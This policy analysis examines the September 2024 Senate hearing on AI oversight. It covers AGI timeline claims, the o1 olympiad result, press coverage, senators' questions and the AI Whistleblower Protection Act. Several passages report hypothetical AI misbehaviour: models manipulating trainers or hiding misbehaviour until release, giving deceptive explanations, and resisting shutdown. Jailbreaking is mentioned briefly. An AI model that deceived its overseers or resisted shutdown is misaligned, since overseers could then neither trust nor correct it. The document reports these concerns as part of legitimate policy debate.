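At that rate, the total chance reaches 50% after about 20 years, in the mid-2040s. But a constant yearly chance is unrealistic if each year's models are better than the last. If the chance is instead 1.7% in the first year, 3.4% in the second and about 5.2% in the third, the three-year total is still 10%. If it keeps rising by the same amount each year, the total reaches 50% in the ninth year. "At least 10%" also allows a three-year total of 20%, which would put the 50% mark in the tenth year even with a constant yearly chance.

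These figures are an illustration, not Saunders's forecast. He gave no yearly probabilities and no date by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The figures show that someone could agree with everything he said and still expect AGI to take two decades.

### Did o1 win a gold medal?

Saunders's one example of rapid progress was o1, a model OpenAI had announced five days before the hearing. He told senators that he had trained for years in high school for an international computer science competition, and that the new system "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal". The competition was the International Olympiad in Informatics, where the world's best secondary-school programmers write code to solve six problems.

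The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that OpenAI's system scored 213 points at the 2024 olympiad, in the 49th percentile, under the same rules as the human contestants, with a ten-hour limit and up to 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. Saunders told senators about the gold medal but did not mention that the system had been allowed 200 times as many submissions as the contestants.

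The number of submissions matters because the olympiad divides each problem into subtasks and counts a contestant's best score on each. A system allowed 10,000 attempts can submit almost every program it writes and use the grading software to identify the correct ones, but a system allowed only 50 has to judge which programs are likely to be right before submitting them.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI's 2025 paper, describes how the system made that selection. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on test inputs it had also written, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtasks. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 points on average, so the method gained 57. It still fell 149 points short of the score with 10,000 submissions,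 because the system had often written a better answer but failed to select it.

The system also differed from the o1 available to the public, because OpenAI had trained it further on programming problems and built the selection method specially for the contest. A member of OpenAI's reasoning team, posting on the programming site Codeforces as yummy, was more careful than Saunders. He or she wrote that the gold-level programs were the highest scoring of 10,000 and that there was "still a ways to go" to top human performance.

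Saunders was right that there had been a leap. In simulated Codeforces contests, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. But he overstated the result he cited, and according to the transcript, no senator or fellow witness questioned his claim.

Saunders misdescribed what o1 had done, but his claim soon became true of later systems. OpenAI's 2025 paper reported that o3, the successor to o1, scored 395.64 on the same 2024 problems with 50 submissions, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reported that another OpenAI system reached a gold-level score in the olympiad's online track in 2025, and that only five of the 330 human contestants beat it. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026)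 reported that a system called Ultra-CC beat every human contestant the following year, scoring 535.4 points to the winner's 498.27 under the contest's own time and submission limits.

Even a genuine gold medal in 2024 would have been limited evidence that AGI would arrive in three years. An olympiad problem has a complete specification and a computer that grades the answer immediately. Most jobs have neither, and the charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work.

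### Weapons, stolen models and the Superalignment team

Saunders said that o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had reported this in its safety documents for the model. The finding was narrower than Amodei's 2023 forecast about AI enabling many more people to carry out an attack. Saunders was more worried about later systems. He said OpenAI had pioneered some of this testing but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and might miss a dangerous capability in future.

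OpenAI had already denied a similar charge about GPT-4o. After the Washington Post reported that the company had finished that model's safety tests in one week, OpenAI replied that it had taken "no shortcuts in our safety process", according to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*.

Saunders's claim about theft drew more directly on inside knowledge. He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so, or say when the weaknesses existed or whether OpenAI had fixed them. When Blumenthal asked about incentives, Saunders offered an explanation, saying that OpenAI valued "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that made extra work for researchers. The Decoder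 repeated the accusation but printed no reply from OpenAI.

The accusation matters whether or not AGI is close, since GPT-4 already existed, but a short timeline would make it more serious. Saunders described a foreign government stealing an advanced system before its makers knew it was dangerous. The United States and the other country would then each fear what the other might do with it.

Saunders's third accusation concerned his old team, Superalignment, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI more capable than its supervisors. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Saunders said the problem was hard because trainers reward a model when it appears to do the right thing, so a sufficiently capable model might learn to manipulate them or hide its misbehaviour until after release. He said the team had to work out its methods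 as it went along, that it no longer existed, and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

The departures are well documented. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, both left in May 2024, and Leike publicly criticised the company's priorities. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. He had already left the company, so his count was an outsider's estimate. The claim about resources is harder to check. In a letter from the office of Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, senators asked OpenAI what share of its computing it was giving to safety research, if not 20%.

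Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, and it did have improvements to cite. That week it gave a new Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, wide powers over model releases. A few weeks earlier it had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release. Saunders doubted that the company would be ready in time. The weight his doubt deserves depends on when AGI arrives, because a company that improves steadily might be ready for it in 2035 but not in 2027.

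Like Toner, Saunders asked for testing by outsiders before and after a model's release, and said developers should have to share the results. He also wanted an independent oversight body, as well as a government contact and legal protection for employees who raise concerns. He thought companies should know in advance which requirements would apply once a model became dangerous. Otherwise, he warned, they would have to decide at the last minute, after spending billions of dollars.

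### Mitchell and Harris on the date

The other two witnesses declined to give a date, for different reasons. Margaret Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team and now worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. She told the senators she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She could make sense of a system that did well on many tasks people do, but she said it was a mistake to add those tasks together and call the result "basically like humans."

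In her written statement, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, she went further and called "general purpose" a myth. She argued that developers train models on data that happens to contain many different tasks, and that people who call the result general are not saying which tasks it can do. She preferred systems built for particular tasks because developers could test them more rigorously and keep them within the setting where they were useful.

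Mitchell's objection is serious for a definition like "roughly as smart as a human", which doesn't say which abilities count or how to compare them. It matters less for the charter's definition, since economists could in principle check whether machines outperform people at most paid work. Toner thought that policy didn't need a perfect definition, because companies were spending billions of dollars on machines that could do a growing share of human tasks. That is a fair reason to prepare, but checking later whether a forecast was right still requires a clear definition.

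Later olympiad results also count against one version of Mitchell's view. OpenAI's specially built contest system scored 213 under the contest rules, and o3 easily beat it without any selection strategy designed for the contest. o3 had more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, but high performance clearly didn't require it. However, Mitchell's case for specialised systems rested on control, which the scores don't measure.

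She did not dismiss catastrophic risk. She wrote that a model might activate weapons while giving deceptive explanations, and that this was most likely if its training data contained similar material. If so, better research into how data shapes behaviour would help with both present and existential harms. Saunders worried that models might find new ways to deceive their trainers, which carefully selecting data might not prevent. The o3 results include a small, harmless example of a model acquiring a strategy nobody designed. During training, o3 began to write slow but simple programs to check the answers of its faster ones. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because human programmers use the same technique and its training data may well have described it.

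David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta, and was teaching at the University of California, Berkeley. When Blumenthal asked for predictions, he said the answer "might not be that important for you". Harris had attended conferences run by Stuart Russell alongside researchers trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and had not been sure whether to share their fears. But he found almost no disagreement with them on policy. Like them, he wanted licensing, registration, liability and labels for AI-made content, in his case to protect elections, children and victims of discrimination.

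Harris was right about those four measures, which are worth considering whether AGI is three years away or thirty, but other decisions depend on the date. An agency that takes five years to set up cannot help with a danger that arrives in three, and labels on fake videos will not prevent model theft. Toner's testimony also supports this. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said that it "depends entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, and was somewhat less concerned if they were not.

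### How "plausible" became "AGI in three years"

The Decoder's headline quoted Saunders as saying that an AGI system "could be built in as little as three years". The headline left out his qualifier, "plausible", although the full sentence appears in the article. The article also repeated his gold medal claim without mentioning the extra submissions.

Other outlets went further. Geeky Gadgets reported that Saunders had revealed that OpenAI was closer to AGI than previously thought, possibly within three years, though he had not compared its progress with earlier expectations. The newsletter Natural 20 gave the same three-year timeline under a heading about a "LEAKED DOC", although he had delivered the statement in public and the committee had posted it online.

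TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* kept Saunders's word "plausible" but garbled Toner's testimony by cutting her time ranges. Its quotation skips from "a goal that many people inside those companies" to what those people believe would happen if they succeeded. Readers therefore saw Saunders's three-year figure but not the 10 or 20 years that she said many insiders expected.

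An opinion article in Time the next month called AGI "an impending reality". It repeated Blumenthal's "one to three years" as the latest prediction and named Saunders among those who thought AGI might be three years away, though it said nobody knew the date.

The Decoder, TechTarget and Time all left out the 10% and "probably going to be longer". One likely reason is that Saunders said them only in the last minutes of a long hearing, while "as little as three years" was in the written statement that reporters could copy. The three-year figure also makes a better headline than a 10% chance of something vaguer.

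Some of the coverage barely dealt with the date. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) opened with the call for oversight and then quoted Saunders on poor security. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) took its headline from the problems of employees who want to speak out. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended the hearing, stressed the witnesses' message that it was not too late to act.

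## How senators responded in September 2024

Seven senators questioned Toner, Saunders, Mitchell and Harris on 17 September 2024. Blumenthal, the chairman, was the only one who asked when human-level AI would arrive. He asked it at the end and told the witnesses they didn't have to answer. Most other questions were about how AI companies behaved, how government could oversee them, and what harms AI was already causing.

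### What the senators asked about

The questions in Hendrix's transcript fall into 21 exchanges, counting one senator's unbroken run of questions on one subject as a single exchange.

| Subject | Exchanges | Senators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' safety practice | 4 | Blumenthal (3), Hawley |
| China, and whether regulation harms competitiveness | 2 | Hawley, Blumenthal |
| Elections | 2 | Klobuchar, Blumenthal |
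| When human-level AI will arrive | 1 | Blumenthal |
| AI that acts by itself, and its link to AGI | 1 | Blackburn |
| Privacy | 1 | Blackburn |
| Child safety | 1 | Blumenthal |
| Journalism | 1 | Klobuchar |
| Liability | 1 | Kennedy |
| Licensing | 1 | Kennedy |
| Labels for AI content | 1 | Kennedy |
| Expertise in government | 1 | Durbin |
| Government testing of models | 1 | Padilla |
| How training data affects models | 1 | Padilla |
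| Whistleblower protection | 1 | Blumenthal |
| Openly released models | 1 | Blumenthal |

Some of the boundaries between exchanges are a matter of judgement. For example, Hawley's three questions about OpenAI count as one exchange, and so do Blumenthal's question about a Californian election law and his follow-up about how tech companies reacted to it. Counting every question separately would give company safety practice a larger share, but there would still be only one question about dates.

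Saunders was the only witness who gave his own AGI timeline, and Blumenthal was the only senator who questioned him. Blumenthal did not ask why Saunders thought three years was plausible or what gaps remained. He also did not ask about Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4, which is surprising given how often senators worry about Chinese espionage.

Senators also came and went during the hearing. Blumenthal left for a floor vote while Hawley chaired, and Blackburn said the day's many hearings had members "running back and forth". After Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, finished his questions, the only senators who spoke were Blumenthal and Blackburn. Saunders gave his 10% estimate in the last few minutes, so Blumenthal may have been the only senator who heard it.

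### Blumenthal's "latest prediction"

Toner had described a current disagreement among insiders, many of whom expected AGI in 10 or 20 years and some in one to three. Blumenthal used both ranges in his opening remarks, but he presented the shorter one as newer. He said the idea of AGI in "10 or 20 years" was no longer far off, then gave one to three years as the latest prediction. A listener would conclude that the forecast had recently fallen from decades to a few years.

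Blumenthal had some basis for the short figure, since Saunders's statement also mentioned three years. But the one-year figure came only from Toner's account of the insiders with the shortest timelines, and her case for acting didn't depend on those timelines. Blumenthal could have quoted the figure of 10 or 20 years and made nearly the same argument.

Blumenthal went on to say that AI as smart as people could deceive and manipulate them, and could have "a mind of its own when it comes to warfare". He was clearly taking AGI seriously, as he had for some time. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, shows him using much the same language in July 2023. He said then that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" and was "here and now", and he warned of an AI that would resist being turned off.

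In September 2023, Blumenthal heard William Dally of NVIDIA tell the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. Dally seems not to have persuaded him, since Blumenthal said a year later that human-level AI was "very far from science fiction."

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2024), in *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, praised Blumenthal's "steep learning curve" since May 2023, when the senator mistook a warning about human extinction for one about jobs. The praise seems fair, but most of that learning had happened by July 2023, more than a year before Toner and Saunders testified. Blumenthal said he hoped the hearing would give his colleagues the urgency he already felt.

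### Hawley tests Altman's assurances

Hawley wanted to check the promises AI executives had made to the subcommittee. He read Toner a passage from Altman's 2023 testimony and asked whether it was accurate. In the passage, Altman said that OpenAI tested each new system extensively before release and brought in outside experts and independent auditors.

Toner said that this description of the company could be accurate, but that what mattered was how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. Altman's description would fit a company that involved its safety team from the beginning of a product's design, but also one that handed the team something a couple of weeks before the launch deadline and asked it to do its best. Toner's answer was more useful to Hawley than a flat denial because it showed that senators could learn very little about safety from a true assurance.

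Hawley also asked about her accusation that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She said confidentiality limited her answer, and returned to Microsoft's unapproved release of GPT-4 in India. She praised the idea behind OpenAI's newer "preparedness framework", its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, but noted press reports that the company had reassigned the respected expert it hired to run the preparedness team. She said people at several companies had told her they wanted outside rules to help them slow down.

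Then Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner answered that it depended on how fast the company's research progressed, which made the AGI timeline central to his question. The obvious follow-up was to ask what OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were and how likely she thought they were to come true. Confidentiality might have stopped her from answering the first part, but Hawley was short of time and moved on to China without asking.

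He said that many witnesses had told the subcommittee to do little or nothing about AI for fear of losing a race with China, and he asked Toner why she disagreed. She replied that the competition was important but that people used it as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She also cited surveys in which consumers were less willing to use a product if its description mentioned AI. If sensible rules made people trust the technology more, the rules could help American companies.

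This suited Hawley, who distrusted both China and large American companies, because Toner gave him an expert's reason to regulate AI companies without softening his position on China. A week earlier, he had attacked the chipmaker Intel for investing in Chinese AI while cutting American jobs, according to his office's *Hawley Exposes Intel Corporation for Investing Billions in Chinese Tech* (2024).

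A short timeline would complicate her argument, though. If AGI is 15 years away, a regulation that delays American developers by six months probably won't decide who builds it first. If it is two years away and China is one year behind, six months is half the lead. A stolen model could wipe out the lead immediately. Hawley had witnesses who could have discussed both problems, but he didn't raise either.

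### Durbin, Kennedy, Klobuchar and Padilla

Dick Durbin of Illinois, the Democratic chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, asked whether officials could regulate the AI industry without a team and technology close to its own. He also asked how the roles of government and private companies in AI compared with their roles in earlier projects. The government had funded, staffed and built the Manhattan Project, he said, and he thought private companies had played a larger part in the race to the moon. Quantum computing work seemed to him to be entirely private, and he had met an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose job was to try to prove that one company's project didn't work.

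Durbin used the Manhattan Project as a comparison to ask who employed the experts. Mitchell said the government could hire them, though big tech companies were offering million-dollar pay packages. She suggested that government auditors could work inside companies under confidentiality agreements. Harris cited the launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, as an early lesson in how hard it was for the government to recruit technical staff. Durbin didn't connect his question to AGI timelines, though a short timeline would have made it more urgent because such staffing problems take years to fix.

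Kennedy asked Harris for short answers on whether labels would tell consumers that they were talking to a "robot", what good a licence would do, and why existing law on negligence and contracts wasn't enough. Toner answered the last question, saying that it was unclear who should be responsible when AI caused unintended harm, and that liability for software flaws was not a promising precedent. Kennedy told the witnesses that the American people "don't understand what you're talking about", and that he often didn't either. He was complaining about explanations of regulation, but his remark makes it less likely that the more abstract warnings about AGI had got through to him.

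Klobuchar's deadline was the presidential election, seven weeks away. She was promoting two bills on AI in campaigns. One, with Hawley, would ban fakes that impersonated candidates, and the other, with the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski, would require labels on political advertisements. Both had passed the Senate Rules Committee, but she said Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was "having an issue" with them. She also asked Mitchell about AI companies training models on journalists' work without paying. Mitchell said she knew many journalists who had lost their jobs, and that models trained on old articles could not report what was happening now.

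Padilla asked what success would look like for the AI Safety Institute's recent agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Toner thought outsiders would find it hard to judge because much of the testing would happen in private, so she said Congress should keep asking the institute whether it had the access, money and staff it needed. She added that some talented people wanted to work for the government but found its hiring process impossible. Padilla also asked about how training data affects a model's behaviour, which Mitchell compared to baking without recipes.

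Of the four senators, Padilla asked the questions most relevant to AGI, though he didn't mention it. A government that tests unreleased models is more likely to notice that human-level AI is close than one that relies on company announcements.

### Blackburn's question about AI agents

Blackburn began with privacy. Meta had announced that it would train AI on British users' public posts, and she asked what limits companies should face. Toner said she understood that Meta was already doing this in the United States, where legal protection was weaker.

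Blackburn then asked about the difference between intelligence and agency, or between "systems that think and systems that can act". She asked whether the two posed different threats and whether the distinction was relevant to AGI. She and Blumenthal were the only senators who mentioned AGI.

Toner said that agency and intelligence were different but closely related. Companies were already adding software to chatbots so they could act on their own, although the results were still basic. The early goal was a personal assistant that could book a flight. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of consumer AI, had proposed the more ambitious goal of giving an AI perhaps $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million. Toner said many people in the field were excited that they might be on a path to systems that could pursue very complicated goals in the real world.

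This was probably the best question of the afternoon for understanding AGI timelines. A chatbot that describes a cyberattack needs a person to carry it out, but an agent could do it alone. Legislators can also follow agents' progress by asking how long and complicated a task agents can finish without help. But Blackburn had run over her time, and she closed with the promise of AI for Tennessee's industries and her bill to protect performers' voices and likenesses.

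### Blumenthal and the date of human-level AI

In his first round of questions, Blumenthal had asked Harris whether trust and safety teams had shrunk at every company. Harris said there had been large layoffs across the sector, although TikTok had hired many of the people laid off. He also said he knew of at least two big tech companies that used a metaphor in which regulators are a bear chasing a group of companies, and the bear eats the slowest. A company therefore only needs to stay ahead of the worst offender and has little reason to invest in safety beyond that.

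With more time at the end, Blumenthal returned to company behaviour and read out Leike's resignation message, in which Leike said OpenAI was not on course to handle its next models safely. Saunders, whom Leike had managed, said OpenAI was not ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons, and that users could still get around every current model's safeguards with prompts (jailbreaking). Mitchell and Harris said safety staff struggled to get promoted because they could not point to the disasters they had prevented. Blumenthal also covered whistleblowers, elections, sexual images of children and openly released models.

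Finally he asked what he called "the 64 billion question", which was when AI would be as smart as people. He said the answer mattered because companies would put such a system on the market even if no standards existed. Saunders gave his 10% estimate, and Harris and Mitchell questioned whether a date was useful or even meaningful. Toner, who had given the figure of one to three years, did not reply.

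Blumenthal agreed with Harris that the date wasn't that important, because AI was already causing harm. He then said that if someone told him not to worry for five or ten years, he wouldn't believe them, "because the consequences of getting it wrong are so disastrous".

Taken literally, this doesn't follow. The size of a disaster tells you nothing about when it will happen. But he probably meant that he would not rely on such a promise, and there is a good argument for that. Suppose Congress waits. Let *p* be the chance that dangerous AI arrives before the safeguards do, *L* the harm that earlier action would have prevented, and *C* the cost of acting early. Acting early is worthwhile if

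*p* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is 100 times *C*, a chance of just over 1% is enough to justify acting. Anyone arguing for delay would have to be about 99% sure that there was time, and it's hard to see how anyone could be when experts disagreed as much as Toner had said.

Blumenthal compared waiting to ignoring the next pandemic on the grounds that it "won't happen for a hundred years". If a pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year, one will start about once a century on average, but there is still a nearly 10% chance of one in the next ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%). He suggested that a century had passed between flu pandemics, but there were flu pandemics in 1957, 1968 and 2009, which strengthens his point.

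The analogy is weaker as a reason not to care about the date. Past pandemics provide a basis for estimating how often they occur, but nobody has ever built AGI. AGI would, however, result from deliberate work by a few companies, and people inside them can see how that work is going. Better information could therefore improve the forecast, and some safeguards are worth adopting only if AGI is fairly close. Blumenthal had two former OpenAI insiders in front of him and could have asked what evidence would change their estimates.

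His answer also makes it harder to judge what he believed about the timeline. He opened the hearing by using a short timeline to create urgency, and closed it by saying that the timeline hardly mattered. The two statements are consistent because he thought that present harms justified regulation anyway. But that position, like his framework, is compatible with either a short or a long timeline.

### After the hearing

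Blumenthal adjourned without mentioning written questions, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing lists the four witnesses' statements but no questions for the record. Senators or their aides may have followed up in private, but there is no public sign that anyone asked Toner or Saunders more about dates.

Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, was more hopeful. He suggested in TIME the next month that the hearing "might have broken through" in a way that earlier discussion of AGI had not. He quoted Blumenthal's remark about one to three years and Hawley's praise for witnesses without a vested interest. Neither is good evidence of a breakthrough, because Blumenthal had been saying similar things since July 2023 and Hawley did not mention AGI at any point in the hearing.

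Of the seven senators, only Blumenthal treated AGI within a few years as a serious possibility, and he had held similar views before he heard these witnesses. Hawley plainly believed what they said about OpenAI's behavior, but that is separate from believing their timelines. The other five said too little to show what they thought about timelines. With five minutes each, they may have chosen subjects on which they already had bills.

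Few of the seven senators had a formal role in national security. Blumenthal is the only one listed among the members at a Senate Armed Services Committee meeting that April (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2024), so he was the only one who helped write the annual defence bill, and he was also the one who least needed persuading. He and Hawley also sat on the Homeland Security committee, and *Business Meeting on July 24, July 31, & September 18, 2024* (Kilbride, 2024) records their votes there.

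Control of the subcommittee soon changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* named Blackburn as chair for 2025 and 2026, with Klobuchar as the senior Democrat. Hawley and Blumenthal remained members but could no longer decide when the subcommittee held a hearing on AI or whom it invited.

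## Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

The witnesses at the September 2024 hearing disagreed about whether anyone could usefully predict when AGI would arrive, but Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked the Senate to protect AI company employees who report dangers. Eight months later Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill that closely matched their request, although it grew mostly out of a dispute over OpenAI's contracts that had begun before the hearing.

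### Dangerous but legal

The United States has no general whistleblower law. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, government employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal protection for private-sector workers mostly covers reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York is an exception.

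Suppose a researcher finds that a new model can help novices grow a dangerous virus, and managers release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, the researcher has no crime to report, and in most states the company could probably fire them for telling the government.

In an exchange that Whistleblower Network News published, Toner told Blumenthal that a potential whistleblower had to guess whether a concern was enough of a financial issue for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Saunders said employees also didn't know which part of the government would understand a technical warning. Mitchell had found no official to ask, so she had taught herself when speaking out would break a confidentiality agreement. Blumenthal agreed that failing to build safety features into a product might be harmful and unethical without being illegal.

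Toner added that the need for protection went "hand in hand with the lack of other rules". If Congress made it illegal to release a model without certain tests, anyone who reported that a company had skipped them would be reporting illegal conduct. A law protecting people who report dangers would partly substitute for the safety rules that Congress had not passed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have forbidden him to criticise it for the rest of his life. He refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned.

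Vox reported on the contracts that May. Departing staff who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that let OpenAI cancel the equity. OpenAI soon told former employees that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless the company had made a matching promise to them, and it dropped the terms from its standard exit papers. Former staff still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

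Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage had achieved this without help from the law. The threat had been powerful because equity makes up much of the pay at AI companies, and employees of a private company can usually sell it only when the company arranges a sale. A company can therefore put pressure on former staff for years without cancelling their equity.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name. Six of the OpenAI signatories, including four who still worked there, stayed anonymous. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

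The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The letter, which Saunders attached to his Senate testimony, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish critics through equity or other benefits they have already earned.
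2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, because an employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and that employee might be wrong. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed. They were asking for voluntary promises, which a company could later withdraw.

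### The complaint to the SEC and the senators' letters

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the company had made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards and get its consent before giving information to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

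The complaint relied on an SEC rule against contracts that impede reporting to the commission. Imposing such a contract is a violation even if it silences nobody. In the 2024 fiscal year, one company paid $18 million in a case under the rule. But the rule protects only reports about possible breaches of securities law. It would cover an OpenAI employee's report that the company had misled investors about safety testing, but not a report merely that a model was dangerous. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, describes the same limit in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

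Senators then wrote to OpenAI directly. Schatz's July letter asked about computing for safety research, and also whether the company would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements and remove other terms that could penalise employees for speaking publicly. Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, was one of its five signatories. In early August, Grassley wrote to Altman about what the senator's office later called "the alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs" (non-disclosure agreements).

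Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Schatz's group that the company had removed the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff, again except where the promise was mutual. He also reaffirmed its commitment to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety work, now across the whole company instead of one team. His answer dealt with the contracts that had caused the scandal but gave no legal protection to an employee who reported a danger that broke no law.

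### What Grassley's bill would do

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and bind anyone who pays them for their work. Its definition of AI is broad enough that the bill would cover a bank that builds its own lending software as well as OpenAI, but the definition excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors.

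A protected report could concern a breach of federal law connected with AI; a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security; or a security lapse that could let someone steal an AI system at or beyond the state of the art. The second category would fill the gap that Toner described. Saunders's testimony that he and hundreds of other engineers could have taken GPT-4 fits the third almost exactly, and he would not have needed to show that OpenAI had broken a law.

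The bill is less likely to protect a forecast. An insider who told a senator only that AGI might arrive within three years would not have described a specific danger or a security lapse. The same is probably true of someone who revealed that an unreleased model was doing half of a company's research, unless they could connect this to a danger the company had neglected. The bill would therefore give more protection to Saunders's claims about conduct than to the private evidence of progress that Congress would need to judge a timeline.

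The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect whistleblowers who are wrong about the facts, as long as they "reasonably" believe what they report. A sincere but far-fetched fear would not be enough. This standard is slightly stricter than the one in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, in which Luskin, a Princeton researcher, wrote that whistleblowers need only act in good faith.

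To be protected, whistleblowers would also have to report to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The bill does not mention journalists, the public or outside safety organisations.

An employer could not fire, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish someone for a protected report. An employee who thought this had happened would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal court and jury if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. The procedure comes from a law for airline workers. The employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. (The airline law also gives workers only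 90 days to file the first complaint, a limit that Grassley's bill appears to adopt.)

The burden of proof could decide many cases, because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under the bill, she could win without proving that her warnings were the only reason she was fired.

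A successful whistleblower would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. It is unclear whether lost pay includes equity. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer out of work for two years would lose about $1.11 million. If a court doubled only the cash half, the award would also be about $1.11 million, just enough to cover the loss. It would fall short if the shares had risen in the meantime.

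No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the whistleblower into private arbitration first. Under the bill, Kokotajlo could have signed OpenAI's agreement and still reported a danger to Congress, but he could not have signed it and then criticised OpenAI in public. The bill might not have protected his equity either, because it forbids punishing someone for making a report, and OpenAI threatened him for refusing to sign a contract.

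### Objections to the bill

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but would change much of it. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. A company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had nothing to report. They think whistleblowers would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. That somewhat overstates the burden, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief in both, but the phrase still gives the company's lawyers another point to dispute.

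They also worry about outside evaluators, who often test unreleased models through a partnership between their organisation and the developer. The bill does not protect these evaluators against a developer that pays them nothing. Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests this is a serious risk. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Grassley, who had co-written the law's whistleblower provision, protested.

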